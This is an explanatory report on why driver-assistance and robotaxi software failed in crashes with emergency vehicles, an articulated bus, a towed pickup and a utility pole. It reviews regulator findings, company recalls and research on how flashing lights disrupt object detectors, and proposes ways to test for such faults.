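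The way NHTSA found the Tesla crashes could also make emergency vehicles look like a special problem even if they are not. The agency opened the case because of a cluster of crashes at emergency scenes, where police and firefighters are already present and a collision with a fire truck is likely to make the news. A Tesla that hits a broken-down sedan at night attracts less attention. Determining whether Autopilot handled emergency vehicles worse than other stopped vehicles would require knowing how often it encountered each. NHTSA published neither figure, and it did not break down the 211 frontal crashes by what the car hit.

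The evidence of driver inattention is stronger. Drivers had at least five seconds to see the hazard in 54% of the crashes that NHTSA could measure, and most braked very late or not at all. Inattention explains why drivers did not intervene in time, but not why the car failed to brake.

In its 2021 notice, NHTSA wrote that the driver of a Level 2 car still has primary responsibility for spotting obstacles. In 2022 it added that foreseeable misuse by the driver does not rule out a defect. On that reasoning, NHTSA could find Autopilot defective for failing to keep drivers watching, without deciding how well it detected objects.

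Tesla also puts the responsibility on drivers. It says Autopilot and Full Self-Driving require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel, and its recall report states that the driver is the operator of the vehicle. After the NTSB's findings on Culver City, Tesla told Fortune (2019) that its data showed drivers using Autopilot "remain safer than those operating without assistance," and that Autopilot repeatedly reminds drivers to stay attentive.

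The safety comparison between driving with and without Autopilot is weak evidence. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off air bags or similar devices, and only 18% of crashes reported to police set off air bags. That gap affects both sets of figures, so it does not necessarily favor either. A bigger problem is that Tesla intends Autosteer mainly for controlled-access highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads.

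At about 4 a.m. one day in February 2023, a Model S hit a fire truck on Interstate 680 in California, killing the car's 31-year-old driver and seriously injuring his brother. The truck stood diagonally across the highway with its lights flashing, much as at Culver City. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case* (2026) reports that Autopilot had been on for about 12 minutes and that the driver had generally kept contact with the wheel. The judge allowed the family's misrepresentation claims to proceed and called the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading." Tesla settled on undisclosed terms less than two months before a trial set for October 2026, where a jury might have had to weigh the driver's share of responsibility against Tesla's.

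### What the recall leaves unknown about detection

If the recall made drivers more attentive, crashes into fire trucks should become rarer even if Autopilot detects the trucks no better than before. A fall in crashes would therefore be weak evidence of better detection. Better detection could also mislead NHTSA by making the new attention checks look more effective than they are. Tesla has released other updates, outside the recall, that NHTSA considers related to its concerns. In its recall query, NHTSA is examining why Tesla left them out.

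NHTSA wrote to Tesla and other carmakers to ask how their systems detected emergency scenes and how the companies validated software changes, but the agency's published analysis does not include the answers. Individual crash reports often don't help either. Lambert (2026) found in *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* that Tesla had redacted the narrative and the operational design domain from its federal report on a fatal crash in Missouri, and described this as Tesla's usual practice.

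NHTSA dealt with detection more directly in two later investigations. It wrote that Ford BlueCruise's limits in detecting stationary vehicles at highway speeds and at night appeared to be factors in the crashes it investigated. In March 2026 it upgraded an investigation into how Full Self-Driving, in 3.2 million Teslas, works when conditions impair the cameras' view. NHTSA (2026) reported that in every crash in one group, the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The investigation may reveal more about how Tesla's cameras perform, but it is not about parked emergency vehicles.

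### What a separate test would have to include

A test slice of parked fire trucks would probably have exposed the late response at Culver City if it included a lead vehicle moving out of the way. As in the Uber case, testers would have to score when the car began to brake as well as whether it detected the truck, because the car at Culver City did detect the truck, but only half a second before impact.

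That slice alone could not show whether the fire truck was the cause. Engineers would also have to run the same approach with an ordinary car in the truck's place. They could also vary the vehicle's angle, its warning lights, the time of day and whether there is a lead vehicle. With two options for each of these five conditions, including vehicle type, there are 32 combinations, or 320 runs if each is run ten times.

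If the Tesla brakes late for an ordinary parked car as well as a parked fire truck, the software has a problem with stationary objects in general, and training it on more images of fire trucks would help little. If it brakes late only for the fire truck, the truck's shape or size is a more likely cause. If the delay appears only at night with the warning lights on, engineers should suspect the lights, which may interfere with camera-based detection.

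These runs would not test the driver, because a professional on a test track expects the obstacle, while the drivers in the crashes NHTSA investigated had often gone many minutes without needing to intervene. To test Autopilot's attention controls, Tesla would need ordinary drivers who had used the system long enough to relax, and a safe way to put a stationary vehicle in their path, such as a driving simulator.

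## An experiment on flashing emergency lights and object detectors

Flashing emergency lights can make image-recognition software miss a car that it detects easily when the lights are off. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025), from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, the University of California, Irvine, and the technology company Fujitsu, tested this in *PaniCar* after the 16 Tesla crashes that NHTSA had listed by 2022. They found the weakness in four widely used object detectors but could not determine whether the lights contributed to those crashes. They also found that a large driving dataset lacked the images needed to test for the weakness.

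### What the researchers filmed

The researchers bought emergency lights online, mounted them on the roofs of ordinary cars and filmed the cars with the lights off and on. They used seven driver-assistance cameras: the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, one from a carmaker they call "manufacturer C," and five dashcams sold with features such as lane or collision warnings. They then ran the footage through four publicly available object detectors (YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN) and did not use any of Tesla's software. All four detectors were trained on COCO, a general collection of labelled photographs.

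A detector gives each object it finds a confidence score between 0 and 1. In one recording from the Tesla, a white Honda Civic had its lights off for 15 seconds and on for the next 15. With the lights off, the scores for the car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, they swung widely, and those from YOLO, SSD and Faster R-CNN sometimes fell below 0.4. In two frames from another Tesla recording, SSD scored the car at 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on, though these frames don't show how low the score usually was.

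Feldman and colleagues attribute the drop to lens flare, in which bright light scatters inside the lens and spreads across the image. The flare changed the car's colors in the frame. To check that the flashing caused the swings, the team measured how often the scores rose and fell in footage from one dashcam. All four detectors' scores had a peak at about 1.3 cycles per second that was absent with the lights off. In a laboratory, a light sensor pointed at the same kind of lights recorded a peak at the same frequency. The match is strong evidence that the swings were a response to the flashes rather than random noise.

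The size of the effect depended heavily on the lights. The team filmed 14 flash patterns, seven from a blue set and seven from a blue-and-red set. Faster R-CNN still scored the car above 0.9 in about 90% of frames with the blue set, but scored it below 0.4 in about 20% of frames with the blue-and-red set. Brightness or the flash pattern may explain the difference. Color probably doesn't, because blue, yellow and red lights all made the scores much less stable in a separate test.

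### How a low score becomes a missed car

A detector proposes many boxes in every frame, and most of the low-scoring ones are shadows, reflections or bits of background. Engineers therefore set a detection threshold, the minimum score a box needs for the software to treat it as an object. The software discards any box below the threshold and passes no information about it to later stages.

Suppose a detector gives a parked police car scores of 0.95, 0.70, 0.35, 0.20, 0.55 and 0.92 in six successive frames as the car's lights flash. With a threshold of 0.5, the software misses the car in the third and fourth frames, and the planner may treat the lane as clear in those frames. The software would miss the car in one frame with a threshold of 0.3 and in four with a threshold of 0.8.

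Lowering the threshold reduces misses but also produces more false detections. Vacalebri-Lloret, Banchero and colleagues (2026), in *A 360° Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection*, measured this trade-off for a detector that finds emergency vehicles by their blue lights. At a threshold of 0.50, it found 97.3% of the vehicles, and 89.3% of its detections were correct. At 0.75, it found only 81.6% of the vehicles, but 97.9% of its detections were correct.

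Carmakers face the same choice between braking for nothing and failing to brake for a real vehicle. Flashing lights make it harder because the detector's confidence score for the same parked car can be well above the threshold in one frame and well below it a fraction of a second later.

The danger depends on how long each gap lasts. At 1.3 flashes per second, each cycle takes 0.77 seconds. If the score is too low for 20% of each cycle, the detector loses the car for about 0.15 seconds at a time. A vehicle traveling at 65 mph covers about 15 feet in that time. Software that tracks the car from one frame to the next could bridge a gap that short. If the lights keep the score down for several cycles, the software would have to track the car without new detections for much longer.

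### Why tracking did not solve the problem

Tracking is supposed to keep a record of an object from one frame to the next. Feldman and colleagues added three trackers (OC-SORT, DeepSORT and ByteTrack) to Faster R-CNN and found that none made up for the lost detections.

The result for ByteTrack is surprising because its developers designed it for objects whose scores drop. *ByteTrack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a partly hidden person whose score falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and then to 0.1. A tracker that ignores everything below 0.5 loses the person. ByteTrack first matches high-scoring boxes to the objects it is already following. For each object left over, it then looks for a low-scoring box close to where it expects the object to be. If it finds one, it continues the track. It discards low-scoring boxes that match nothing. *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking*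 (2025), a survey, describes ByteTrack and its derivatives as central to the best current trackers.

ByteTrack can still fail in bright flare, because the tracker has nothing to match if the detector draws no box around the car at all. It keeps a lost object in memory for 30 frames, or one second of typical video, so it can recognize the police car as the same one after each flash. But it does not report the car's position to the planner while the car is undetected.

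The evidence against ByteTrack is weaker than it first appears, because Feldman and colleagues present the tracking results as graphs of confidence scores. A tracker can keep following an object with a low score, so falling scores do not show whether ByteTrack lost the car or for how long. Counting the frames in which each tracker reported the car's position would have shown this.

Flicker can also delay the start of a track. *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric* (2017) introduced DeepSORT, which treats every new track as tentative for three frames and deletes it if the detector misses the object in any of them. The delay matters most when a vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals a fire truck, as at Culver City, because the software has no earlier track of the truck. At 30 frames per second, the steady part of a slow flash cycle would usually last long enough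 to start a track, but a rapid strobe might not allow the detector to find the truck in three consecutive frames.

### Darkness and distance

To measure the effect of daylight, the researchers used a phone to film a gray Ford Fiesta from 16 feet away every 15 minutes as the light faded. With the emergency lights on, Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.95 in the brightest conditions and 0.59 in complete darkness. All four detectors became less stable as it got darker. But a score of 0.59 would still pass a threshold of 0.5, so darkness and flashing lights together do not always make a detector miss a car.

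Camera settings also affected how much the scores varied. They varied more at slower shutter speeds and less when the camera was more sensitive to light, while frame rate made no difference. Two carmakers using the same detector with different camera settings could therefore get different results.

The tests covered distances of about 10 to 100 feet. Faster R-CNN's average score was highest at 33 feet. At closer distances, the lights washed out much of the image, and farther away the flare hid the car. A car at highway speed needs about 300 feet to stop with ordinary cruise-control braking, so the tests did not cover the distance at which it would have to start braking.

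### The missing night images

The team looked for images to retrain the detectors in BDD100K, a dataset of 100,000 driving images, and classed about 27,500 of them as night scenes. The dataset had effectively no night images of emergency vehicles with their lights on, so a developer who tested only on BDD100K could have reported good results at night without learning anything about how a detector handles those lights.

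Vacalebri-Lloret and colleagues faced a similar shortage a year later. They found no specialized dataset of lit blue emergency lights, so they built one from YouTube videos of European police cars, ambulances and fire engines, with 3,049 images and 10,437 labels. One reason for the shortage is the labor of labeling. *Patterns of Vehicle Lights* (2023), a paper on building such datasets, notes that people have to label vehicle lights by hand, including features that change over time. A single image may also show a flashing light while it is off.

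Feldman and colleagues filled the gap with synthetic images, which they made in two ways from the 27,500 night scenes. In the first, a short program painted a red or blue glow at a random place in each image. In the second, they trained a neural network on about 1,000 BDD100K images and 1,000 YouTube images to add the effects of emergency lights to a scene. The same training produced a second network that removes the flare.

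### What the remedy achieved

The team's remedy, Caracetamol, runs two detectors side by side and combines their results. The original detector processes the original frame, which preserves everything it could already find. A copy retrained on the synthetic images processes the frame after the second network has removed the flare.

The researchers tested the parts of this system on 243 YouTube videos of real emergency vehicles, totaling more than 30,000 frames. The table gives each detector's average confidence score and, in brackets, the share of detections that scored above 0.5. The retrained versions learned from the images with painted glows.

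| Detector | Original | Retrained | Retrained, with flare removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 (51%) | 0.54 (89%) | 0.71 (100%) |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 (71%) | 0.80 (91%) | 0.81 (95%) |
| SSD | 0.49 (47%) | 0.40 (27%) | 0.56 (56%) |

The average score rose by about 0.20 for YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. Nearly all of the gain for Faster R-CNN came from retraining, which adds no delay when the car is running. Removing the flare took another 4 to 5 milliseconds per frame, much faster than most of the four existing flare-removal methods the team tried. None of those four methods raised the average score to 0.6.

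Retraining with synthetic images made SSD worse, so they do not reliably make up for missing real ones. The benefit also depends on the score threshold. With retraining and flare removal, every YOLOv3 detection scored above 0.5, but the share above 0.8 fell from 24% to 7%. A carmaker that used this version alone and kept a threshold of 0.8 would lose detections.

None of the team's measures counts false detections, so a detector could improve on all of them while also reporting cars that aren't there. The flare-removal network was also trained partly on the YouTube collection that the test videos came from, which may have made the results better than they would be on unfamiliar footage.

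Vacalebri-Lloret and colleagues instead trained a detector to look for the lights themselves. It found a stationary light 165 feet away in 93% of frames at night and 23% by day, because the light stood out more in the dark. Its range was short for highway driving, but the researchers used a small, weak light and wide-angle cameras. A forward-facing camera with a narrower view might do better. A car could use both kinds of detector, so that it could still detect a fire truck by its lights when the flashing hides the truck's shape.

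### Could this explain the Tesla crashes?

Ben Nassi, one of the researchers, said in *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car's Automated Driving System*, a WIRED article reposted by Ben-Gurion University, "I do not claim that I know why Teslas crash into emergency vehicles." On a web page about an earlier version of the study, which used only the five dashcams, Feldman, Shams and colleagues point out that Teslas also used other sensors, such as radar. In the 2025 paper, they added footage from a Tesla but repeated the warning that Tesla's detectors might behave differently.

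Flicker is a more plausible explanation for some of the crashes than for others. Most of those on NHTSA's first list happened after dark, when the effect is strongest, but the Culver City crash happened in the morning, when it should have been weak. The emergency braking on the Tesla in that crash required the camera and radar to agree. In a similar car at night, a gap in the camera's detections could in principle have delayed braking even if the radar had detected the truck.

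NHTSA's reply to the researchers gives the idea limited support. The agency said it knew of some driver-assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately when emergency flashing lights were present." It did not name the systems or say that the lights had caused the failures. Tesla told the researchers that the matter was outside its program for reporting security flaws.

Earlence Fernandes, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who was not involved in the study, told WIRED that the research appeared sound. But no independent team appears to have repeated the experiment, with the same detectors or with a carmaker's own software. Carmakers may already train their systems on enough emergency scenes to avoid the problem.

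In the nearest test on production cars, the American motoring organization AAA examined automatic emergency braking with a pedestrian dummy in high-visibility clothing. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) reports that the clothing did no harm by day, but that at night its effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, depending on the car. The clothing does not flash, so flicker cannot be the cause, but the results show that clothing meant to make people visible can make a production car miss them.

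A carmaker could cheaply run the emergency-light test on its own system by filming the same parked vehicle at night with its lights on and off, from 30 and 300 feet away. The test would need video because a still image might be taken between flashes. The carmaker should record the longest gap in detection as well as the share of frames in which the system misses the vehicle.

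## Cruise, Waymo and vehicles joined together: an articulated bus and a towed pickup

In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco and two Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix hit vehicles that their software had detected but whose movement it had predicted wrongly. The Cruise robotaxi hit a city bus made of two sections joined by a hinge, and the Waymo robotaxis hit a pickup attached to a tow truck that was pulling it backwards. The crashes injured nobody, and both companies recalled their software.

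### The bus on Haight Street

On March 23, 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi unit, was traveling along Haight Street when a city bus pulled out of a stop ahead of it. The bus was articulated, with two sections connected by a flexible joint. It moved into the car's lane and stopped. The car braked too late and hit the bus's rear bumper at about 10 mph. Claims Journal (2023), which took the location from Cruise's filing with California, describes the damage to the car as moderate, while Cruise called it minor.

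Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) lists three conditions for the failure. The software had to detect both sections of the bus, and the bus then had to move so that its rear section completely hid the front one. The bus also had to slow down close to the car within a few seconds of the front section disappearing. The software could then wrongly infer that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would keep moving with it.

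The rear section of the bus was in front of the car and slowing down. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, explained in Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* that the car reacted to what it predicted the front of the bus would do instead of what the rear was doing. Cruise's software kept using its forecast for the front after the car could no longer see it, whereas Uber's software in Tempe had discarded the record of a pedestrian's earlier movement each time it relabelled her.

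Cruise's software correctly treated the bus's two sections as moving together, but it used that link only to predict the motion of the visible rear section from the hidden front one. It could also have used the link in reverse, because the slowing of the rear section was good evidence that the front had slowed too.

### Why a hinge complicates the forecast

A simpler mistake is to treat a hinged vehicle as one rigid body. A rigid body has a single heading, so software can calculate where every part of it is going from its position, heading, speed and rate of turn. But the two parts of a hinged vehicle can have very different headings.

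Suppose a bus has two 30-foot sections, with the front one turned 30 degrees from the rear one. If the software represents the bus as a single 60-foot box in line with the front section, the tail of the box will be 30 × sin 30° = 15 feet to one side of the actual tail, which is more than the width of a lane. The forecast of the bus's motion will also be wrong, because the two sections turn at different times. When the front has straightened out in its new lane, the rear is still crossing into that lane, but the single box would have the whole bus in line.

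Cruise described a different mistake, saying its software had recognized that the bus could bend and had predicted the motion of two connected sections. A simpler program that treated the visible rear section as an ordinary vehicle would probably have braked sooner, because it would have relied only on that section, which was slowing. Cruise traced the fault to a software release of January 12, 2023, ten weeks before the crash, but did not explain what the release had changed. The release may have been an attempt to handle bending vehicles better.

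Two outside accounts differ from Cruise's. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, by a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, reports that the software estimated the position of the back of the bus from the dimensions of a normal bus, and rejected lidar data that had detected it correctly. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) says the tracking system ignored the rear half of the bus in favor of the front half. This second account places the failure in tracking instead of prediction, but agrees with Cruise's that the front half took priority.

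The difference affects which test would have found the fault. Comparing the software's estimate of the bus's position with its true position would have revealed an error in locating the back of the bus. If Cruise's account is correct, the software could still have passed that test, because its error was in predicting where the bus would go next.

Cruise's account is the most detailed of the three, and the company filed it with the federal regulator. The IEEE Spectrum article attributes its version to Cruise but does not say where Cruise gave it. Cruise's account still warrants caution because no independent reconstruction of the crash appears to exist, and *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* criticizes how Cruise handled the aftermath of a far more serious crash that October. An outside test of the software is now unlikely, since NHTSA has noted that Cruise is no longer in business and that none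 of its driving software is on public roads.

### What a short delay costs

A forecast that is wrong for less than a second can be enough to cause a crash. Suppose a car is traveling at 8 meters per second (18 mph) and can brake at 4 meters per second squared. It needs 8² ÷ (2 × 4) = 8 meters to stop. If a bus has stopped 12 meters ahead, the car has 4 meters to spare, which it covers in half a second. Any longer delay means a collision:

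| Delay before braking | Distance left | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 8 m | None (the car just stops in time) |
| 0.75 seconds | 6 m | 4 m/s (9 mph) |
| 1 second | 4 m | 5.7 m/s (13 mph) |
| 1.5 seconds | 0 m | 8 m/s (18 mph) |

The impact speed rises steeply at first because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few meters. In this example, a car that brakes a quarter of a second too late hits the bus at half its original speed.

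A wrong forecast can use up those 4 meters. If the rear of a bus is moving at 5 meters per second and starts to brake at 2 meters per second squared, it will travel 6 meters in the next two seconds. Software that assumes a constant speed will forecast 10 meters. New sensor readings will keep correcting the bus's current position, but each new forecast will place the bus too far ahead as long as the software assumes it isn't slowing.

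### Cruise's remedy and its claim of rarity

Cruise updated all 300 affected vehicles on March 25, two days after the crash. Vogt wrote that Cruise had tested and validated the update, that it would significantly improve driving near articulated vehicles, and that the same problem would not recur. Cruise did not publish what it had changed, how many scenes it had tested or which vehicles were in them. The recall also covered tractor-trailers, according to the NHTSA filing that Claims Journal quotes, and it is unclear whether Cruise tested the update on them.

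After the update, Cruise kept investigating how often the problem could arise, and on March 29 it decided to file a recall. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the full version of its notice to NHTSA, Cruise called the crash an "anomalous occurrence." Vogt considered the problem exceptionally rare because Cruise's cars had driven more than a million miles without a human driver and had no other collision of this kind, and because such crashes were extremely unlikely in simulation even under very similar conditions.

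The million miles are weaker evidence than they seem because the cars had been running the faulty code only since January 12, so their earlier miles could not have revealed the fault. A single crash in ten weeks is also compatible with underlying rates from about one every seven or eight years to more than five every ten weeks. The simulations are better evidence because Cruise could repeat the scene many times with small changes, but the company published no figures from them.

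Vogt wrote that Cruise's cars encountered articulated buses like this one every day, and that this bus had behaved reasonably and predictably. The unusual part was the combination of the vehicles' positions, the car's speed and the moment the bus slowed. A developer testing for such a fault therefore needs many variations of the same scene.

Cruise's previous recall also involved a prediction error, but about an ordinary car. In June 2022, a Cruise robotaxi began a left turn across the path of an oncoming Toyota Prius, then stopped in the middle of the intersection. According to IEEE Spectrum, the software had predicted that the Prius would turn, although it was going too fast to do so. The Prius hit the robotaxi, injuring two people, and Cruise recalled the software in 80 vehicles.

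### The towed pickup in Phoenix

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards, driving straight along a center lane meant for left turns. The pickup stuck out at an angle into the lane to the right. A Waymo robotaxi came up behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck did not stop, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup, also with its front left corner. Neither robotaxi was carrying passengers.

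Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) covers 444 vehicles whose software could mispredict the motion of some towed vehicles. The error could occur if the wheels on the towed vehicle's rearmost axle were turned significantly to one side, so that it stayed at an angle to the tow truck instead of following in its track.

When a tow truck pulls a pickup backwards, the pickup's front wheels, which steer, are at the back. They follow the tow truck if they point straight, but if they have been left turned, they roll to one side and swing the pickup out until they point in the direction of travel. The pickup's angle to the road then equals the steering angle. If the wheels were turned 30 degrees and were 13 feet behind the hitch, they would run about 6.5 feet to one side of the tow truck's path while it drove straight. Waymo did not publish the actual angle.

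An ordinary trailer behaves differently because its wheels are fixed straight ahead. If it is at an angle θ to a vehicle that is driving straight, the angle shrinks with the distance traveled, s, according to

dθ/ds = −sin θ / L

where L is the distance from the hitch to the trailer's axle. The trailer loses roughly 63% of its angle each time it travels that distance. With L at 13 feet, an angle of 30 degrees falls to about 11 degrees after 13 feet, 4 degrees after 26 feet and 1.5 degrees after 39 feet. At 35 mph, 39 feet takes less than 0.8 seconds.

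Software that modeled the pickup's motion as a trailer's would therefore have forecast that the pickup would be back behind the tow truck, and mostly out of the robotaxi's lane, in under a second. A second later, when the pickup had not moved over, the software would have made the same forecast again.

This explanation is plausible, but Waymo has not disclosed what its software actually predicted. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the failure to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles, which is consistent with this explanation. The software might also have had trouble because the pickup faced the robotaxi while moving away from it, and vehicles normally move in the direction they face. That seems less likely to be the main cause, since Waymo's definition of the defect depends on the angle and the offset and does not mention which way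 the towed vehicle faces.

If the trailer explanation is right, Cruise and Waymo made related mistakes, because both companies' software predicted that the back of a joined vehicle would follow the front. That assumption was sound on Haight Street, but Cruise's software was wrong about how the front was moving. In Phoenix, the towed pickup did not follow the tow truck's path.

Waymo pointed out that the tow truck's driver was towing the pickup improperly. That is relevant to who was at fault, but the pickup's motion was not hard to forecast. Both vehicles were going straight, so a forecast that the pickup would keep the same direction and speed would have been about right. The same is true of the bus, if the forecast had also accounted for its braking.

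### Two crashes in two minutes

Waymo reported both crashes to NHTSA. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-7013* (2024), an online copy of the first report, puts the first crash at 10:25 a.m. Pacific time, with the robotaxi heading south at 35 mph. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-6878* (2023) puts the second at 10:27, with the robotaxi heading east at 23 mph. By then the tow truck had turned onto another street, and the pickup was still sticking out into the next lane. Waymo described the damage as minor, though one vehicle needed a tow after the second crash.

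Waymo's failure occurred at two speeds on two streets. This suggests that, unlike Cruise's, it did not depend on precise timing, and that Waymo's cars would have hit a pickup at that angle quite often. The evidence is limited because both cars hit the same pickup and Waymo did not report whether any of its other cars passed it safely.

The second crash also illustrates how a fleet differs from a group of human drivers. Suppose 1,000 unusual towing combinations are on the road, and ten cars pass each one. If human drivers have a 1% chance of crashing on each pass, there will be about 100 crashes, spread over roughly 96 combinations. If a fleet's software instead handles 990 combinations perfectly and fails every time on the other ten, there will also be 100 crashes, but all of them will involve those ten combinations. The fleet's crashes cluster because every car runs the same software and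 makes the same mistake.

The size of a cluster of collisions depends on how quickly the company reacts. Two minutes was too short for Waymo's engineers to diagnose a prediction error. A faster precaution would be to warn nearby Waymo cars to keep away from any moving vehicle that another Waymo car has just hit. Waymo did not mention such a warning in its recall report.

A larger fleet also encounters rare objects more often. The affected software dated from March 2022, and Waymo reported only this one pickup in the 21 months before the fix. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the fleet at 4,488 driverless vehicles, about ten times the number in the 2024 recall. If each car met such a vehicle as often as before, the fleet would now encounter one about every two months.

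Cars can also repeat an error over a longer period. In 2026, several Waymo robotaxis drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California restricted the company's freeway driving on November 11 because its cars kept entering these zones. These incidents are a less clear example than the Phoenix crashes, because construction zones differ from one another and Waymo may have changed its software between incidents.

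The cars in a fleet can share a cellular network as well as software. Koopman and Widen describe a mass stranding of robotaxis that reports attributed to an overloaded network during a concert, even though the concert was not on the street where the cars stopped. Testing one car at a time would not reveal this kind of problem.

Shared software also lets one update correct the whole fleet, an advantage Vogt emphasized after the bus crash. Waymo's update for badly towed pickups covered 444 vehicles, whereas a human driver who learns to keep clear of them does not pass the lesson on to hundreds of other drivers.

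### Waymo's remedy and recall

Waymo began installing its fix on December 20, nine days after the crashes, and finished on January 12, 2024. Cars without the update would presumably have made the same mistake. Cruise had finished in two days, but a faster release leaves less time for testing. Waymo told NHTSA that it had "developed and evaluated" the update and told the public that it had tested the fix rigorously, but it did not describe the tests or report any results.

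Waymo also said that the chance of encountering vehicles in this configuration was "exceptionally low," but gave no figure. The risk depends both on how often a robotaxi meets such a vehicle and on how often its software fails when it does. After two crashes in two minutes, Waymo had reason to think that the failure rate was high.

Waymo discussed the crashes with NHTSA five times, starting on December 15, before its safety board decided on February 7 to file a recall. The company called the recall voluntary but wrote that it had carefully considered points NHTSA raised in these discussions. Every affected car had been running the new software for a month by the time the public learned of the defect.

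NHTSA sent back the first version of Waymo's report. In a letter dated February 14, *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2024), the agency told Waymo to identify the component involved and explain how it had determined which vehicles to recall. It did not ask for test results, which the rule on defect reports does not require. Waymo and Cruise both left the field for the cause of the defect blank, so the public explanations come from their descriptions of the defect and their blog posts.

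### Would "bus" or "truck" have hidden the problem?

A test category called "bus" would very likely have hidden Cruise's fault. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 encounters with buses, of which 200 involve articulated ones. In ten of those, the rear section hides the front and the bus then brakes close to the car. The software brakes too late in four of the ten and makes no other mistakes:

| Test category | Encounters | Handled correctly |
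|---|---|---|
| All buses | 1,000 | 99.6% |
| Articulated buses | 200 | 98% |
| Articulated buses that brake after the front section disappears | 10 | 60% |

Separating articulated buses from the rest helps a little, but 98% might still look acceptable. The problem becomes obvious only when the category also specifies what the bus is doing. Four failures would then be enough to make an engineer investigate, even in such a small sample.

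The test would also have to start with both sections of the bus visible to the car. If the front section were already hidden, the software would never have perceived both sections, and the failure could not occur. Engineers would then need to vary the speeds, the gap and the number of seconds before the bus brakes. Ten values for each would give 1,000 runs, which is practical in simulation.

The labels "bus" and "truck" also separate vehicles that can cause the same software error. Cruise's recall concerned both articulated buses and tractor-trailers, because the software could mispredict the movement of any vehicle with a joint. Grouping test scenes by whether the vehicle bends would combine the two and give developers more examples to work with.

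In Phoenix, the label "truck" could have been correct for both vehicles but of little use, because the risk came from how they were joined, which separate labels do not record. Even a category for towed vehicles might not have been enough, since most of its examples would be trailers that follow directly behind. Waymo would have needed a category for towed vehicles that stay out of line with the vehicle towing them.

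Waymo is harder to blame for not having that category than Cruise is for not testing articulated buses thoroughly. San Francisco's buses were on Cruise's routes every day, while few engineers would think of a pickup traveling backwards with its steering turned. But Waymo's engineers could have tested for the failure without imagining its cause, by placing a towed vehicle at every angle from 40 degrees left to 40 degrees right, in five-degree steps, and trying each of the 17 angles at three speeds. Several of those 51 runs would probably have ended in a collision, since the real failure happened at both 23 and 35 mph.

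Those runs would be useful only if the simulator kept the towed vehicle at its angle. A simulator that models every towed vehicle as an ordinary trailer would swing it back into line within a second, as the driving software may have predicted, and the robotaxi would pass the test. To avoid building the same assumption into it, engineers could script the pickup's path or tow a real pickup around a closed course with its wheels turned.

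## Waymo's recalls over poles, gates and chains

Four months after its first recall, over the towed pickup in Phoenix, Waymo recalled its software again because one of its cars had hit a utility pole. A third recall followed in May 2025, after 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. None of those collisions injured anyone. The pole crash is the easiest of these failures to explain, because the pole was stationary and the software had detected it.

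### The pole in the alley

On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo car was on its way to pick up a passenger in Phoenix. According to The Robot Report, a robotics news site, wooden poles lined both sides of the alley it took, level with the road and not on a curb. Yellow stripes marked the path for vehicles. The car pulled over and hit a pole. Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, filed under the Standing General Order, lists the pole as on the right side of the alley and the car's speed as 8 mph.

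Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) covers 672 vehicles and lists four conditions, all of which had to hold for such a collision:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no "hard road edge" between it and the surface the car could drive on.
- The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over.
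- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

Waymo does not define "damage score" in its report. The name suggests an estimate of how much harm would result if the car hit the object.

### How a car drives into something it has detected

A planner typically compares many possible paths by adding up each one's penalties for things like hard braking, blocking traffic and touching objects, then picks the path with the lowest total. The penalty for contact has to depend on the object, or the car would brake for every paper bag.

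Suppose a car has to stop in an alley for a passenger. It can pull over to the right, where there is a pole, or stop in the middle and block the alley. With invented costs, the choice looks like this:

| Option | Inconvenience | Damage from contact | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull over, pole scored correctly | 5 | 1,000 | 1,005 |
| Pull over, pole scored too low | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Stop in the middle of the alley | 40 | 0 | 40 |

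With the correct score, the planner stops in the middle of the alley, but the low score gives pulling over a lower penalty than stopping, so the car drives into the pole. In this example, any damage score below 35 would have the same result.

A better detector would not fix the problem. If the planner multiplies a damage score of 10 by the probability that the pole is there, raising that probability from 90% to 100% increases the penalty for contact only from 9 to 10. By MoDitector's measure, this would be a planning error, even though the planner's arithmetic is correct and the wrong damage score came from perception.

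The example also explains Waymo's other three conditions. A low score does no harm while the car has no reason to go near the pole. *The Waymo utility pole crash*, a June 2024 blog post, likewise speculates that the car could have driven down the center of the alley without trouble, and attributes the crash to the combination of a pullover and a pole in an area that the map showed as safe. A hard road edge on the map would presumably have ruled out the path regardless of the score. If a trash can had stood beside the pole, the car would have avoided both.

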